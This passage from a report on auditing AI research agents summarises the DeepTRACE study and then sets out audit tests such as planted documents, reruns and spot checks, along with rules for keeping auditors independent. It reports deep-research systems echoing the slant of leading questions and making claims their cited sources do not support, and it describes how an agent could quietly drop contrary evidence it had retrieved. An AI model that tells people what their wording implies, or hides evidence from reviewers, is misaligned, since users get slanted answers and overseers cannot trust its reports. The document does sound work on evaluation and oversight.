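In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that public research agents often favour the side suggested by a question's wording. They used browser scripts to put 303 questions to nine search and research systems. Of these, 168 were debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A language model split each answer into statements, labelled them as for, against or neutral, and checked them against the system's listed sources. The researchers counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

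The results for the five deep-research systems, which search repeatedly and write long reports, date from 27 August 2025.

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
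| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

GPT-5 also gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate question, and each answer supported the view that the question implied. This is good evidence that the wording shaped its answers.

The exact percentages are less certain. Across 100 checks of whether a source supported a statement, the language model's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, while its table gives 50.3%. These products are more than a year old, so the figures may not describe current versions.

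The measure of one-sidedness is crude. It counts an answer with twenty statements in favour and one against as balanced, and it may count a correct answer to a settled question as one-sided. It also can't show whether the search was fair, because it is based only on the answer. An agent may retrieve good contrary evidence and leave it out, or search narrowly and add a token objection from memory. An auditor with the tool-call record could distinguish these cases by checking whether the agent retrieved and opened contrary documents before it wrote its answer.

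### Who can run these tests

Anyone with an ordinary account can ask paired questions or repeat an audit like DeepTRACE. The other tests require help from the operator or from whoever controls the documents.

| Test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Second search and capture-recapture | The agent's list of retrieved documents and access to the same collection |
| Sampling the rejected pile | The whole collection, and people who can judge relevance |
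| Planted documents | A private copy of the collection that the agent can search |
| Spot checks | A committed list of all runs, and full records of the chosen ones |
| Reruns | The same model version, prompts, settings and documents |

An early version of Alimoğlu's experiment shows why the last row matters. The software picked up settings from the machine it ran on, and two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, about the usual distance between answers to different questions.

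Most of these tests also need someone who knows the subject. A medical librarian can write a good second search for Velorin, but a specialist may have to decide whether a small trial with an ambiguous result counts as contrary evidence. Two people should label the documents independently, because every estimate depends on those labels.

It matters who employs the reviewers. In US litigation, the party that ran the search normally reviews the sample of documents it rejected. That may be tolerable when lawyers must certify their work to a court, but it gives little assurance to an auditor who suspects the operator.

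*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors who examine the safety and security of leading AI companies, and many of these rules would suit audits of searches. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They would also get secure access to confidential information. The proposal has four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

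They also want auditors to set their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming. For a search audit, this means keeping the second set of queries, the planted documents and the choice of runs secret until the operator has committed to its records. The auditor can then publish them so that others can check the audit, but will need new ones for the next audit.
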